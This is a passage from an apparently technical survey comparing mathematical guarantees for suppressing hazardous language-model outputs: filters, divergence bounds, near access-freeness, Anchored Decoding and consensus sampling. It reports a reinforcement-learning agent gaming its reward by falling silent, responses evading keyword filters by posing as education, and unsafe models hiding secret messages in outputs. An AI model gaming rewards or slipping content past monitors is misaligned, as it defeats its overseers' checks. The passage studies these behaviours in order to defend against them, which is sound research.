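They then consider safety filters that may query the model a limited number of times before choosing a response. In their experiments, a black-box filter generated several candidates and chose the one with the lowest keyword-based risk score. A second filter also used length and signs of confidence. The third, a statistical-query filter, used some of its queries to set a risk threshold and then accepted a candidate below it. The prompts came from a collection of cybersecurity scenarios and a public set of unsafe requests. The table gives the percentage of final responses labelled harmful.

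| Model | Filter | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (3B) | Black-box | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| | Length and confidence | 45% | 31% | 29% |
| | Statistical-query | 44% | 30% | 27% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | Black-box | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| | Length and confidence | 33% | 21% | 19% |
| | Statistical-query | 32% | 20% | 17% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | Black-box | 24% | 12% | 9% |
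| | Length and confidence | 27% | 15% | 12% |
| | Statistical-query | 25% | 13% | 10% |

Support preservation cannot explain harm rates as high as those at which the curve levels off, although Dutt and colleagues interpret the levelling-off as a "harm floor" consistent with their theory. If each response to a prompt is harmful with probability p, an accurate filter choosing among n independent responses fails only when all n are harmful, which has probability pⁿ. For p = 0.42 and n = 16, this is about one in a million, whereas the black-box filter left 28% of responses harmful.

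Filter errors could explain the gap. Dutt and colleagues report that many of the surviving responses got past the keyword checks by presenting harmful content as education or analysis. Drawing more candidates does not help if the filter selects a harmful one that avoids the keywords.

Differences between prompts could produce the same pattern even with a perfect filter. Suppose that 26% of prompts always lead to a response labelled harmful, and the other 74% do so 22% of the time. Then 42% of single responses would be harmful, and a perfect filter would leave 26% after either 16 or 64 samples. The observed figures were 28% and 26%. The published averages cannot separate these explanations, but recording how often each prompt produced a harmful response before filtering would help.

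The labels are also uncertain because an automatic rule assigned them by looking for refusals, step-by-step instructions and terms associated with software exploits, and no human evaluators checked the results. On a cybersecurity question, the rule could label every competent answer harmful, including defensive advice. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and do not present the measured rates as lower bounds for all safety systems.

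Their central proposition is also weaker than the levelling-off suggests. For each fixed number of queries, it gives a positive harm rate that no filter can get below, but that minimum can shrink towards zero as the number of queries grows, just as pⁿ does. The proposition also assumes that the filter chooses one of the model's own responses. A filter that always returned a fixed refusal would have a harm rate of zero, but it would be useless. The supporting theorems have only proof sketches, and one relies on a specially constructed task in which harmfulness depends on a cryptographic secret. That theorem shows that some hazards could defeat every efficient filter, but it doesn't show that ordinary hazardous text has this structure.

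## Additive slack and average-case divergences

A pure two-sided bound holds for every response, however rare, so a hazard keeps a probability of at least e^(−ε) p. Most researchers in privacy and reinforcement learning use looser guarantees. Some add a small constant to the ratio bound, and others limit an average over responses instead of the largest ratio. These guarantees can let a hazard's probability fall much further, in some cases to zero.

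They also let other responses become much more likely. A guarantee that treats P and Q alike can't avoid this. If it permits an update that cuts the probability of a hazardous set of responses from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹, it must also permit the reverse update, which raises that probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³. The same is true for any other set that starts at 10⁻⁹ in the developer's own model, because if an update multiplies every probability inside a set by one factor and every probability outside it by another, all the measures below depend only on the set's total probability before and after.

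### The same slack in both directions

With slack δ, the ratio bound between P and Q becomes

Q(E) ≤ e^ε P(E) + δ and P(E) ≤ e^ε Q(E) + δ, for every set E.

Applying the second inequality to H and rearranging gives

q ≥ e^(−ε) (p − δ).

This floor falls to zero only when δ is at least p.

For a hazard with p = 10⁻⁴ and a certificate with ε = 0.1, q must be at least 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ if there is no slack. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the minimum is only slightly lower, at 8.1 × 10⁻⁵. With δ = 10⁻⁴, the update can remove the hazard completely. Reducing the probability from p to q needs a slack of p − e^ε q, so lowering this hazard to 10⁻⁹ takes almost as much slack as removing it.

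The first inequality allows the same slack for increases in probability. A response that the original model could never give can reach probability δ, so at δ = 10⁻⁴ a model answering a million requests could give it about 100 times. An update could also replace a nerve-agent synthesis with an equally likely protocol for growing a pathogen. If the original model gives the synthesis with probability 10⁻⁴ and never gives the protocol, the updated model does the reverse, and nothing else changes, the certificate holds with ε = 0.

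Mironov describes a related ambiguity in differential privacy. A slack of δ may mean that the guarantee weakens gradually in rare cases, or that it fails completely with probability δ, and the pair (ε, δ) doesn't show which. The standard advice is to make δ much smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of people in the dataset. If N is instead the number of responses a model gives, a developer who wants no new hazard to appear in them would need a similarly small δ. But then the lower bound on any hazard with probability above 1/N stays nearly as high as it would be with δ = 0, so the slack lets the developer remove only hazards that users would probably never have seen.

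With ε = 0, the (ε, δ) bound limits total variation, the largest change in the probability of any set of responses. Erasing H lowers its probability from p to 0, so the total variation is at least p, and it is exactly p if no other response becomes less likely. If total variation can be at most τ, H's new probability q must be at least p − τ, and any other response can gain up to τ in probability.

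Optimisation can concentrate that allowance on harmful responses. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study agents that maximise an imperfect reward while staying close to a trusted policy. They prove that under a total-variation limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely. If the reward model overrates a harmful response, training can move the full probability τ to that response, even when the trusted policy would never give it.

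### Rényi divergence

Many private training methods add Gaussian noise, and Mironov notes that the basic Gaussian mechanism cannot satisfy a pure bound for any ε. Rényi divergence suits such methods better. For an order α above 1, it is

D_α(P‖Q) = [1/(α − 1)] ln Σ P(y)^α Q(y)^(1−α).

As α grows, this approaches max-divergence. As α approaches 1, it becomes KL divergence.

At order 2, a limit of ε means that Σ P(y)²/Q(y) ≤ e^ε. To find the floor, write each P(y) as P(y)/√Q(y) multiplied by √Q(y) and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the responses in H:

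p² ≤ [Σ P(y)²/Q(y)] × [Σ Q(y)] ≤ e^ε q.

So q ≥ e^(−ε) p². Hölder's inequality extends this to every order:

q ≥ e^(−ε) p^(α/(α−1)).

With α = 2, p = 10⁻³ and ε = 1, the formula gives a minimum of about 4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ under a pure bound with the same ε. The true minimum is slightly higher, at 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, because the formula leaves out the non-hazardous responses' contribution to the sum. The formula is less accurate when ε is small. At ε = 0.1, it gives 9.0 × 10⁻⁷, but the true minimum is 9.3 × 10⁻⁶. Mironov acknowledges that the inequality behind the formula is not tight when the divergence is close to zero.

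If the developer also limits D_α(Q‖P), exchanging the two models gives

Q(E) ≤ [e^ε P(E)]^((α−1)/α).

At order 2, then, a hazard can fall to roughly the square of its original probability, while another response can rise to roughly the square root of its own. With ε = 1, a response that started at 10⁻⁹ could reach about 4 × 10⁻⁵, a 41,000-fold rise. The response is so rare under P that even this ratio adds little to the average.

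Higher orders restrict both movements. In Mironov's example, with α = 10 and ε = 0.1, an event with probability 10⁻³ can move to between 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.2 × 10⁻³. An event with probability 10⁻⁶ can fall to a fifth of that value or rise to a little over four times it. Anyone using the guarantee therefore has to estimate the bad event's original probability, which a pure bound doesn't require.

Certified unlearning already uses this measure. *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that continues training on the remaining data with added noise until the distribution of models is close to the one that retraining would produce. Closeness is the larger of the two Rényi divergences, so the certificate is symmetric. Under the same privacy constraint, the method reached similar accuracy to the best earlier gradient-based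 method with 2% of the gradient computations on small batches and 10% on full batches. The proofs assume convex losses, which language models don't have, and the certificate compares the result with the retrained model rather than the original.

Researchers often convert a Rényi guarantee to an (ε, δ) one, which can hide the floor. Under the usual rule, which Hsu and colleagues quote, a Rényi limit of ε becomes an (ε + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), δ) bound for any δ between 0 and 1. If the developer reports the bound for δ = 10⁻³, a hazard with p = 10⁻³ appears to have no floor. At α = 2 and ε = 1, the converted bound gives its highest floor for this hazard, 9.2 × 10⁻⁸, when δ = p/2. The direct formula gives a floor four times as high.

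### KL divergence

The usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning, KL(Q‖P), averages the log ratio over responses from the updated model. Suppose an update deletes H and rescales everything else to sum to one. Every remaining response then has the ratio 1/(1 − p), so

KL(Q‖P) = −ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.01, this divergence is about 0.01 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is small even for complete removal because the updated model never gives a hazardous response, so the average contains no term for H.

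In the other direction, complete removal makes KL(P‖Q) infinite, but very deep suppression is still cheap. Cutting H from p to q by rescaling costs

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

Cutting the probability of a hazardous response from 0.01 to 10⁻²⁰ takes a KL divergence of about 0.40 nats. The divergence is an average over the original model's responses, and only 1% of those are hazardous, so each further tenfold cut adds only 0.023 nats. With the same 0.40 nats, a hazard probability that started at 10⁻³ could fall to about 10⁻¹⁷⁷.

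The protection against rises in probability is correspondingly weak. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calculates that raising an output's probability from a very small r to a larger a adds roughly a ln(a/r) to KL(Q‖P). A bound of 0.4 nats therefore lets a response rise from 10⁻⁹ to about 2.5%, a 25-million-fold increase. Even a bound of 0.001 nats, the amount needed to delete a hazard with p = 10⁻³, would let a response that starts at 10⁻⁹ reach nearly 10⁻⁴.

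Unlike a pure ratio bound, a KL limit does not in general cap expected damage. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not exponentially rare, another distribution can have an arbitrarily large average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. The theorem also applies to damage scores. In the last example, if the response causes a billion units of damage, a KL divergence of 0.4 nats could raise the expected damage from 1 unit to 25 million. They also prove that a KL limit does control the average when the distribution is light-tailed, as it appeared to be for the two reward models they tested. But people's losses from dangerous responses need not be distributed like a reward model's scores.

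The result depends heavily on how rare the response is. Kwa and colleagues found a string of tokens that their reward model scored highly, but Llama 2's chat model gave it a log probability of about −1,340. Using that string in 1% of responses would produce a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model. A hazard that users could recognise in many different wordings has a much higher total probability than any one string, so making it common requires far less divergence.

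Budgets in practice can be much larger than 0.4. If a set of responses has probability r, restricting the model to that set gives a KL divergence of −ln r, so a budget of 20 nats allows this for a set that started at 2 × 10⁻⁹. Cohen and colleagues set limits of 10 and 20 nats over 256-token conversations. They trained an agent based on the Mixtral language model to play a teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. An automated judge preferred the original model's conversations 89% of the time. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, because once the conversation had fallen silent, the original model also assigned high probability to silence, and staying silent added almost nothing. Cohen and colleagues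 therefore advise developers to measure KL divergence over the whole conversation instead of per token.

Cohen and colleagues nevertheless consider KL(Q‖P) a better safety limit than total variation, because when it is finite, any response with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q. This guarantee helps less with language models, which normally give every response a nonzero probability.

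After several updates, the KL divergence from the original model can also exceed the sum of the limits on each update. A first update limited to 0.4 nats can raise a response's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 2.5%, and a second with the same limit can raise it to 26%. The KL divergence from the original model is then 4.8 nats, six times the sum of the two limits.

To get a ratio bound from KL(Q‖P), a developer needs to know more about how the log ratio varies. Vyas and colleagues prove such a bound for copyright protection by assuming that the log ratio is nearly always close to its average, and they add an additive slack for the exceptions. The update that raises a response from 10⁻⁹ to 2.5% violates this assumption because the log ratio is 17 for that response and slightly below zero for all others, while the average is 0.4.

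Keeping KL(Q‖P) very small may also make safety training less robust to later fine-tuning. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compared several KL levels in safety training, all low enough to preserve helpfulness. The models that moved further from the reference kept higher safety scores after later fine-tuning.

### Slack for falls only

The two inequalities in an (ε, δ) bound do not need the same slack. A developer can give one value to falls and another to rises:

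P(E) ≤ e^ε Q(E) + δ_down and Q(E) ≤ e^ε P(E) + δ_up.

With δ_up = 0, no response can become more than e^ε times as likely, as under a pure bound. The lower inequality requires only that q ≥ e^(−ε) (p − δ_down). If H has probability p = 10⁻⁴, setting δ_down = 10⁻⁴ reduces its lower bound to zero, so H can be deleted. Deleting it raises the probability of every other response by only 0.01%, which an ε of about 0.0001 allows.

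Privacy theory already has a measure for each slack. *Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2026) defines the hockey-stick divergence, which for text is

Σ max{0, P(y) − e^ε Q(y)}.

This is the smallest δ_down that an update needs, and exchanging P and Q gives the smallest δ_up. *Symmetric Splendor* (2024) also notes that the reverse inequality can have its own parameter. In the earlier three-response example, the update cut the probability of a hazardous answer from 0.010 to 0.001 and that of a less common ordinary answer from 0.090 to 0.054. At ε = 0.1, the update needs no upward slack and a downward slack of 0.039, of which 0.030 comes from the ordinary answer.

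Other researchers have relaxed only one side of the bound when their purpose allowed it. *PANORAMIA* (Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model reveals its training data by comparing real records with synthetic ones. The generator must produce every realistic record with at least e^(−c) times its true probability, but it may also produce poor records, and another version of the condition adds slack. A safety certificate needs the opposite, a strict limit on increases in probability. *Asymmetric Differential Privacy* (2021) makes a similar argument about database queries whose answers must almost never be wrong in one direction. In one example, ordinary differential privacy could meet this requirement only with ε above 8.4.

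The table compares the guarantees for a hazard with p = 10⁻³. The last two columns give the highest probability that another response could reach if it started at 10⁻⁹ or at zero.

| Guarantee | Lowest q | Highest from 10⁻⁹ | Highest from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure two-sided, ε = 1 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 |
| ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁴ both ways | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| ε = 1, δ = 10⁻³ both ways | 0 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
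| Total variation, 10⁻³ | 0 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Rényi order 2, ε = 1 both ways | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 |
| KL, 0.4 nats both ways | 10⁻¹⁷⁷ | 0.025 | 0 |
| KL(Q‖P) only, 0.4 nats | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| ε = 1, δ_down = 10⁻³, δ_up = 0 | 0 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 |

Four of these guarantees allow the probability of a hazardous response to fall to zero, but three of the four also allow a one-in-a-billion response to become at least a million times as likely. The exception is the certificate with only downward slack, which keeps the pure bound's limit on how much a probability can rise. Choosing one direction of KL divergence isn't enough, because it removes the lower bound without providing a strong upper bound.

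Downward slack helps less with common hazards because the strict upper inequality still imposes the complement floor. However large δ_down is, an update can erase a hazard only if p is at most 9.5% at ε = 0.1, or 63% at ε = 1.

The slack also applies to every set of responses, including useful ones. To erase a hazard that makes up 5% of the responses to one prompt, a developer needs δ_down = 0.05. If the same certificate covers all prompts, the model could also stop recommending an ambulance in response to a medical question, provided that no more than 5% of its original responses to that question did so.

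## Bounds that limit increases only

Allowing slack for decreases in probability weakens the lower half of a two-sided bound. A developer can also drop that half and keep only Q(E) ≤ e^ε P(E) for every set of responses E. An update can then delete a rare hazard and still satisfy the bound with a very small ε. Depending on the reference distribution, the certificate may allow the deletion or may require it.

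### Deleting a hazard by conditioning

Conditioning deletes H from the original model's distribution and rescales the rest:

Q(y) = 0 for each y in H, and Q(y) = P(y)/(1 − p) for every other response.

The largest ratio of Q to P is 1/(1 − p), so the update satisfies the one-sided upper bound with ε = −ln(1 − p). For p = 0.01, ε is about 0.01, and no response becomes more than about 1.01 times as likely. But D∞(P‖Q) is infinite, so the update violates every two-sided bound with a finite ε.

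No other way of deleting H needs a smaller ε, because the complement floor comes from the upper half of the bound and still applies:

q ≥ 1 − e^ε (1 − p).

This floor reaches zero only if p ≤ 1 − e^(−ε).

| p | Smallest ε for complete removal | Lowest q at ε = 0.1 | Lowest q at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.447 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.889 | 0.728 |
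| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.989 | 0.973 |

Removing a hazard that makes up 90% of responses requires an ε of at least 2.3, because its probability has to move to the other 10%. Unless the certificate exempts refusals, an ε that large would also allow any other response to become ten times as likely.

A developer can condition a model with a filter by drawing responses from the original model until one passes. If the filter flags a share f of responses, the update has ε = −ln(1 − f), however accurate the filter is. Suppose p = 0.01 and the filter flags 2% of responses, including 99% of the hazardous ones. Then ε ≈ 0.02, but q is still 1.02 × 10⁻⁴, because the filter misses 1% of the hazardous responses and those become about 2% more likely.

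### Rare warnings and common refusals

Like downward slack, a one-sided bound allows an update to delete rare but useful responses. Suppose a user asks how to clean a bathroom, and the original model warns against mixing bleach with ammonia in 2% of its answers. Under a one-sided bound with ε = 0.03, an update could remove all of those warnings. A two-sided bound with the same ε would keep at least 97% of them.

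Common responses are much safer. If the original model refuses a request with probability 0.999, all its other responses have a combined probability of 0.001, which can rise to at most 0.0027 at ε = 1, so the updated model must still refuse with probability above 0.997. The two-sided bound gives the same minimum here. But under the bound that limits only increases, a response with probability 0.6 could disappear at ε = 1.

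The upper bound also limits how much probability any set of responses can lose. By the complement floor, the loss is at most 1 − e^(−ε), which is 9.5 percentage points at ε = 0.1. In the notation for unequal slack, dropping the lower half is therefore equivalent to allowing some downward slack, at most this amount.

Losing rare warnings is a drawback, but a developer can deal with it more easily than with an unknown hazard. Conditioning doesn't cause this loss, since it makes every response outside H slightly more likely. Fine-tuning might cause it, because a warning about toxic gas shares much of its vocabulary with instructions for making the gas. A developer who knows which warnings matter can count them in samples from both models. A few thousand responses are enough to notice that a warning found in 2% of the original model's responses has disappeared.

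### Allowing suppression and requiring it

An upper bound relative to the original model allows q to fall to zero but doesn't require it to fall. The unchanged model satisfies the bound with ε = 0, and at ε = 0.1 the hazard could become 10% more likely. Showing that the update suppressed the hazard therefore requires separate evidence.

The certificate itself can supply that evidence if the reference is a model that the developer trusts to be safe. If S is that model's distribution, the bound on H is

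q ≤ e^ε S(H).

Suppose the original model gives the hazardous response with probability 0.01 and the safe model gives it with probability 10⁻⁹. At ε = 1, the updated model can give it with probability at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁹, so the update must reduce the probability by a factor of at least 3.7 million. The same limit applies to every other hazard that the safe model rarely produces, whether or not anyone has thought of it. A model retrained without the hazardous documents could serve as the safe model S, and the developer would then keep only the upper bound from the usual deletion certificate.

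The bound also limits how much more likely useful responses can become. If the safe model answers a difficult question correctly once in 10,000 attempts, and the developer wants the updated model to do so half the time, ε must be at least ln 5,000 ≈ 8.5. A hazardous response with probability 10⁻⁹ under the safe model could then reach 5 × 10⁻⁶. The approach is useful only if the safe model is far less likely to give hazardous responses than to give the useful ones the developer wants to make common.

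The safe model may also be hazardous. If S(H) is 0.05, even ε = 0 allows the updated model to produce the hazard 5% of the time. Nobody can confirm an S(H) of 10⁻⁹ by ordinary sampling, so the developer's confidence has to come mostly from how the safe model was trained.

### Near access-freeness

Near access-freeness, Vyas and colleagues' copyright criterion, is an upper bound of this kind. To prove copying in the United States, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. The criterion therefore assigns each copyrighted work a safe model trained without access to it. A generative model is k-near access-free if its divergence from each safe model is at most k on every prompt.

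Vyas and colleagues measure k in bits, so their max-divergence version limits each ratio to 2^k, and ε = k ln 2. Ten bits correspond to ε = 6.9 and a factor of 1,024. A factor that large may be harmless for copyright, which protects a particular expression and not the underlying idea. If a safe model would give each token of a 100-token passage a probability of 5%, it would produce the whole passage with probability 10⁻¹³⁰, and multiplying that by 1,024 makes no practical difference. The same factor matters more for a hazard such as a synthesis route, because the idea itself is dangerous and a model can express it in countless ways whose probabilities add up.

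Elkin-Koren and colleagues point out that the criterion is one-sided, whereas differential privacy is symmetric. They say one-sidedness suits copyright better, because a copyright holder has no complaint if a model becomes less likely to reproduce her work, so a model can meet the criterion without satisfying differential privacy. They also note that an algorithm that ignores its training data and always outputs the same wholly original work can fail the test, because the safe models used as the reference may hardly ever produce that work. Likewise, a harmless new ability counts as a violation under a certificate that compares a model with a safe one.

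Training a separate safe model for every copyrighted work would be impractical. Vyas and colleagues need only two:

1. The developer splits the training data in half, with each copyrighted work in only one half.
2. The developer trains a model on each half, giving distributions S₁ and S₂. At least one of the two models has never seen any given work.
3. For each response, the combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities, then divides by the total Z so that the results sum to one: Q(y) = min{S₁(y), S₂(y)} / Z.

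Since the smaller probability is no greater than either one, Q(y) is at most S₁(y)/Z and at most S₂(y)/Z. Z equals one minus the total variation between the two models. The combined model therefore satisfies the upper bound against both with

ε = −ln[1 − TV(S₁, S₂)].

In the paper's main example, each model outputs a different memorised work half the time and otherwise behaves identically. Each work is possible under only one model, so the combined model never produces either, and no one has to identify the works to remove them. The total variation is 0.5 and ε is 0.69, the same ε needed to condition away a hazard with p = 0.5. If each model output its memorised work only 1% of the time, ε would be 0.01.

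No other combination of S₁ and S₂ can achieve a smaller ε. If Q(y) ≤ e^ε S₁(y) and Q(y) ≤ e^ε S₂(y) for every response y, then Q(y) is at most e^ε times the smaller of S₁(y) and S₂(y). Summing over all responses gives 1 ≤ e^ε Z, where Z is the sum of those smaller values. The same bound applies if a developer wants to stay within a factor of e^ε of both the original model and a safe one, so ε has to be larger the more those two models differ.

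Calculating Z requires summing probabilities over every possible response, which is infeasible for long text. A second algorithm, CP-k, avoids this sum by drawing a response y from an ordinary model P trained on all the data and accepting it only if P(y) ≤ e^c Sᵢ(y) for both safe models Sᵢ. Otherwise it draws again. If it accepts a share ν of the draws, the guarantee is ε = c + ln(1/ν). If c is set so that half the draws pass, ε is about c + 0.69.

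Suppose P gives hazardous responses with a total probability of 0.01, each at least a million times as often as either safe model does, and the probabilities of its other responses are all within a factor of 20 of the safe models'. With c = 3, the filter rejects every hazardous response and accepts 99% of draws, which gives an ε of 3.01. The filter uses only the three models' probabilities, so it doesn't require a definition of a hazard. But it would also reject a correct medical answer that P gives more than 20 times as often as the safe models do.

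### How a near access-free model can still copy

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* proves that near access-freeness can fail to prevent verbatim copying. Its first construction uses an unusual training algorithm that stores each work under a description of its ideas and returns the work whenever a prompt matches that description. The training data are split between two models. Given a matching prompt, the model trained on the work returns it with probability 1. Suppose the other model would produce it with probability 10⁻³⁰. Taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each output gives 10⁻³⁰ for the work and zero for everything else, so rescaling raises the work's probability to 1.

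This is consistent with the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because their ε depends on the prompt and equals ln 10³⁰ ≈ 69 here. It shows why a safety certificate needs a single limit on ε for all prompts. If a developer checks ε only on ordinary prompts, the combined model could behave well on all of them and still recite a hazardous document in response to a short description of it. A simple safeguard is to return nothing when the two models have too little in common.

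The second construction works even when ε is small and the same for every prompt. The safe model answers each prompt with a uniformly random bit. The certified model also answers with one bit, but is more likely to give the value of a particular bit in its training data. At ε = 0.1, it can give the correct bit with probability 0.553. A user who repeats the prompt about 500 times and takes the majority answer gets the bit right 99% of the time, and can then recover the next bit in the same way. No single answer resembles the training data, but the values of ε add up over repeated answers, reaching 50 after 500 answers.

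Both constructions use models built to leak, and the paper acknowledges that near access-freeness may still offer useful protection in many natural settings. It also discusses an experimental attack in which Li, Shen and Kawaguchi got infringing images from a version of CP-k by prompting it repeatedly, although their implementation differed from the original algorithm. For hazards, the upper bound still limits the chance that any single response contains a complete synthesis route, but it offers much less protection against a user who assembles the route from many partial answers.

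The paper's alternative, clean-room copyright protection, compares what a user produces after any number of prompts with what the same user would have produced with a model trained without the copyrighted work. A training method passes if every user who would copy with probability at most β using that model has only a small chance of copying with the real one. Differentially private training passes, provided that no copyrighted work contributes to more than one training item. It limits the chance of copying to roughly e^ε β N, where N is the number of copyrighted works that the data draw on. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, a user whose β is one in a billion could still have a 3% chance of copying something, and the paper describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest.

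Some objections to near access-freeness concern only copyright. Legal scholars cited in the paper argue that a defendant who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that she would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. For instructions on making a nerve agent, only the probability that the model outputs them matters, regardless of where it learned them.

### Anchored Decoding

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea one token at a time. It combines a large "risky" model, trained on data that may include copyrighted books, with a small safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text.

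1. Both models calculate probabilities for the next token.
2. The software finds the distribution closest to the risky model's whose KL divergence from the safe model's is within a budget. The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions, rescaled to sum to one, and a short numerical search finds the weight.
3. The software draws a token and subtracts the divergence actually used from the budget. Anything unspent carries over to later tokens.

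The budget also starts with a deduction if the prompt looks like text the risky model may have memorized. To check this, the software computes the log ratio of the risky model's probability to the safe model's for each token of the prompt, then averages the five largest. This average is large for the opening line of a famous novel, so the first few tokens of the response come entirely from the safe model. He and colleagues found that copying mostly begins early in a response, so they concentrate protection there.

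KL divergences add up over tokens, so a budget of 0.1 nats per token limits the divergence over 200 tokens to 20 nats. That total is a weak guarantee by itself. Suppose the safe model gives each token of a 200-token passage a probability of 5%, which gives the whole passage a probability of about 10⁻²⁶⁰. A model that produced the passage 3% of the time could still be within 20 nats of the safe model. Anchored Decoding is much stricter in practice because it enforces the budget along every possible continuation. If it used 0.1 nats on each token, each token's probability could rise from 5% to about 17%, and the whole passage would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵².

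A second version limits the largest ratio at each token instead of the KL divergence, which gives a true max-divergence bound on the complete response. With a limit of 0.1 per token, a 5% token could rise to at most 5.5%, and the passage's probability could reach about 10⁻²⁵². In their tests, this version gave a better trade-off than the KL version between copying and fluency, but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy. They call it a strong alternative.

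Both versions protect against long quotations far better than against short facts. Suppose the two models agree on the first 99 tokens of a response, leaving 10 nats unused, and the next token names a missing reagent to which the safe model gives probability 10⁻⁶. The KL version could raise that probability to about 76%. A ratio limit of 10 nats would allow 2.2%, which is also far too high for a dangerous secret.

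He et al. tested copying on excerpts from 16 novels still under copyright, using six measures of overlap with the original text. They scored each method by how much of the gap between the risky and safe models it closed, and counted 75% or more as high protection. An automated judge rated fluency from 1 to 5. To test factual accuracy, they had the models write biographies and checked each claim against web search results.

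The experiments covered six pairs of models. In one, the risky model was Llama 3.1 70B and the safe model was TinyComma 1.8B, which the researchers trained themselves. Among high-protection settings, Anchored Decoding's best results were 53% of claims supported and a fluency score of 4.02. The safe model alone scored 9% and 3.0. TokenSwap, a rival method that takes the probabilities of common words from the smaller model, scored 44% and 3.77. CP-Fuse, a token-by-token method inspired by near access-freeness, scored 20% and 3.21, though it was designed for two equally capable models trained on separate data. Across all six pairs, Anchored Decoding's accuracy was between 48% and 56%. With the TinyComma pair, it generated text about 10% more slowly than the risky model alone.

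Closing 75% of the gap reduces the excess copying by a factor of four, which is far from deep suppression. The measures average over excerpts, so they provide little information about very rare events. He and colleagues acknowledge that the method inherits whatever risk the safe model has. They also warn that it may suppress rare facts that nobody owns, because a large gap between the two models can come from either memorised text or useful knowledge.

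### Consensus sampling

Anchored Decoding requires the developer to know which model is safe. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) remove that requirement in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. They assume that at least s of m models are safe, without knowing which. Their main concern is harm that nobody can detect by inspecting the response, such as a security flaw in a long program or a secret message hidden in an image. Besides s, the algorithm has one setting, the maximum number of rounds R.

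1. The software picks one of the m models at random and draws a response y from it.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the m models would have given y.
3. It accepts y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all m.
4. If it rejects y, it starts again. After R rejections it abstains, returning no response.

The table shows a case with three models, two of them safe, so m = 3 and s = 2. The third model gives the hazardous response 80% of the time.

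| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of all three | Average of two smallest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.433 | 0.300 | 0.69 |
| Answer B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.67 |
| Hazard | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.80 | 0.267 | 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

Drawing from a random model would give the hazard 27% of the time. Consensus sampling draws it equally often in the first round but almost always rejects it, because two of the three models hardly ever produce it. The average of all three probabilities cancels, so the chance of drawing and accepting a response in a given round is the average of its two smallest probabilities. One round therefore returns answer A with probability 0.3, answer B with probability 0.2 and the hazard with probability 10⁻⁶, and otherwise returns nothing. With R = 4, the algorithm abstains 0.5⁴ ≈ 6%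 of the time and returns the hazard with probability 1.9 × 10⁻⁶.

The risk theorem follows from the same cancellation. The average of the s smallest probabilities of a response can't exceed its average over any other s models, including the safest ones. Adding this up over the responses in H and over R rounds gives

q ≤ R × (average hazard probability of the s safest models).

In the example, the limit is 4 × 10⁻⁶. The theorem amounts to a one-sided bound relative to the average of the safe models, with ε = ln R, or 1.4 for four rounds. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a response can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information from the unsafe models. For R = 4 this is 2.3 bits, or 1.6 nats, far less than the 67 bits of a 20-digit card number. These limits apply to a single use of the algorithm, and leaks can accumulate over many uses.

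Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images with three sources based on the same image generator, one of which hid a fictitious card number in its images. On 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. Given the small number of prompts, these rates are consistent with the 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% that the theory predicts for this setup. But the two safe sources agreed perfectly because they were the same model, and independently trained models would not.

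That agreement determines whether the method is useful. Kalai and colleagues measure the overlap of two models by summing the smaller of their two probabilities for each response, which is the quantity Z in the algorithm of Vyas and colleagues. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the chance of abstention after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, whatever the third model does. Guaranteeing a chance below 5% takes 29 rounds, which gives an ε of 3.4. With an overlap of 10⁻⁶, it would take about 6 million rounds, and the upper limit for a hazard with probability 10⁻⁹ would rise to 0.6%.

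Overlaps that small are realistic for long responses. Two good models may answer a question with the same facts in different words, and every difference in phrasing reduces the overlap. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues in which even models trained by identical methods overlapped very little. The method is better suited to short, constrained answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest having each large model write a short hint for the same small, trusted model, which then writes the response.

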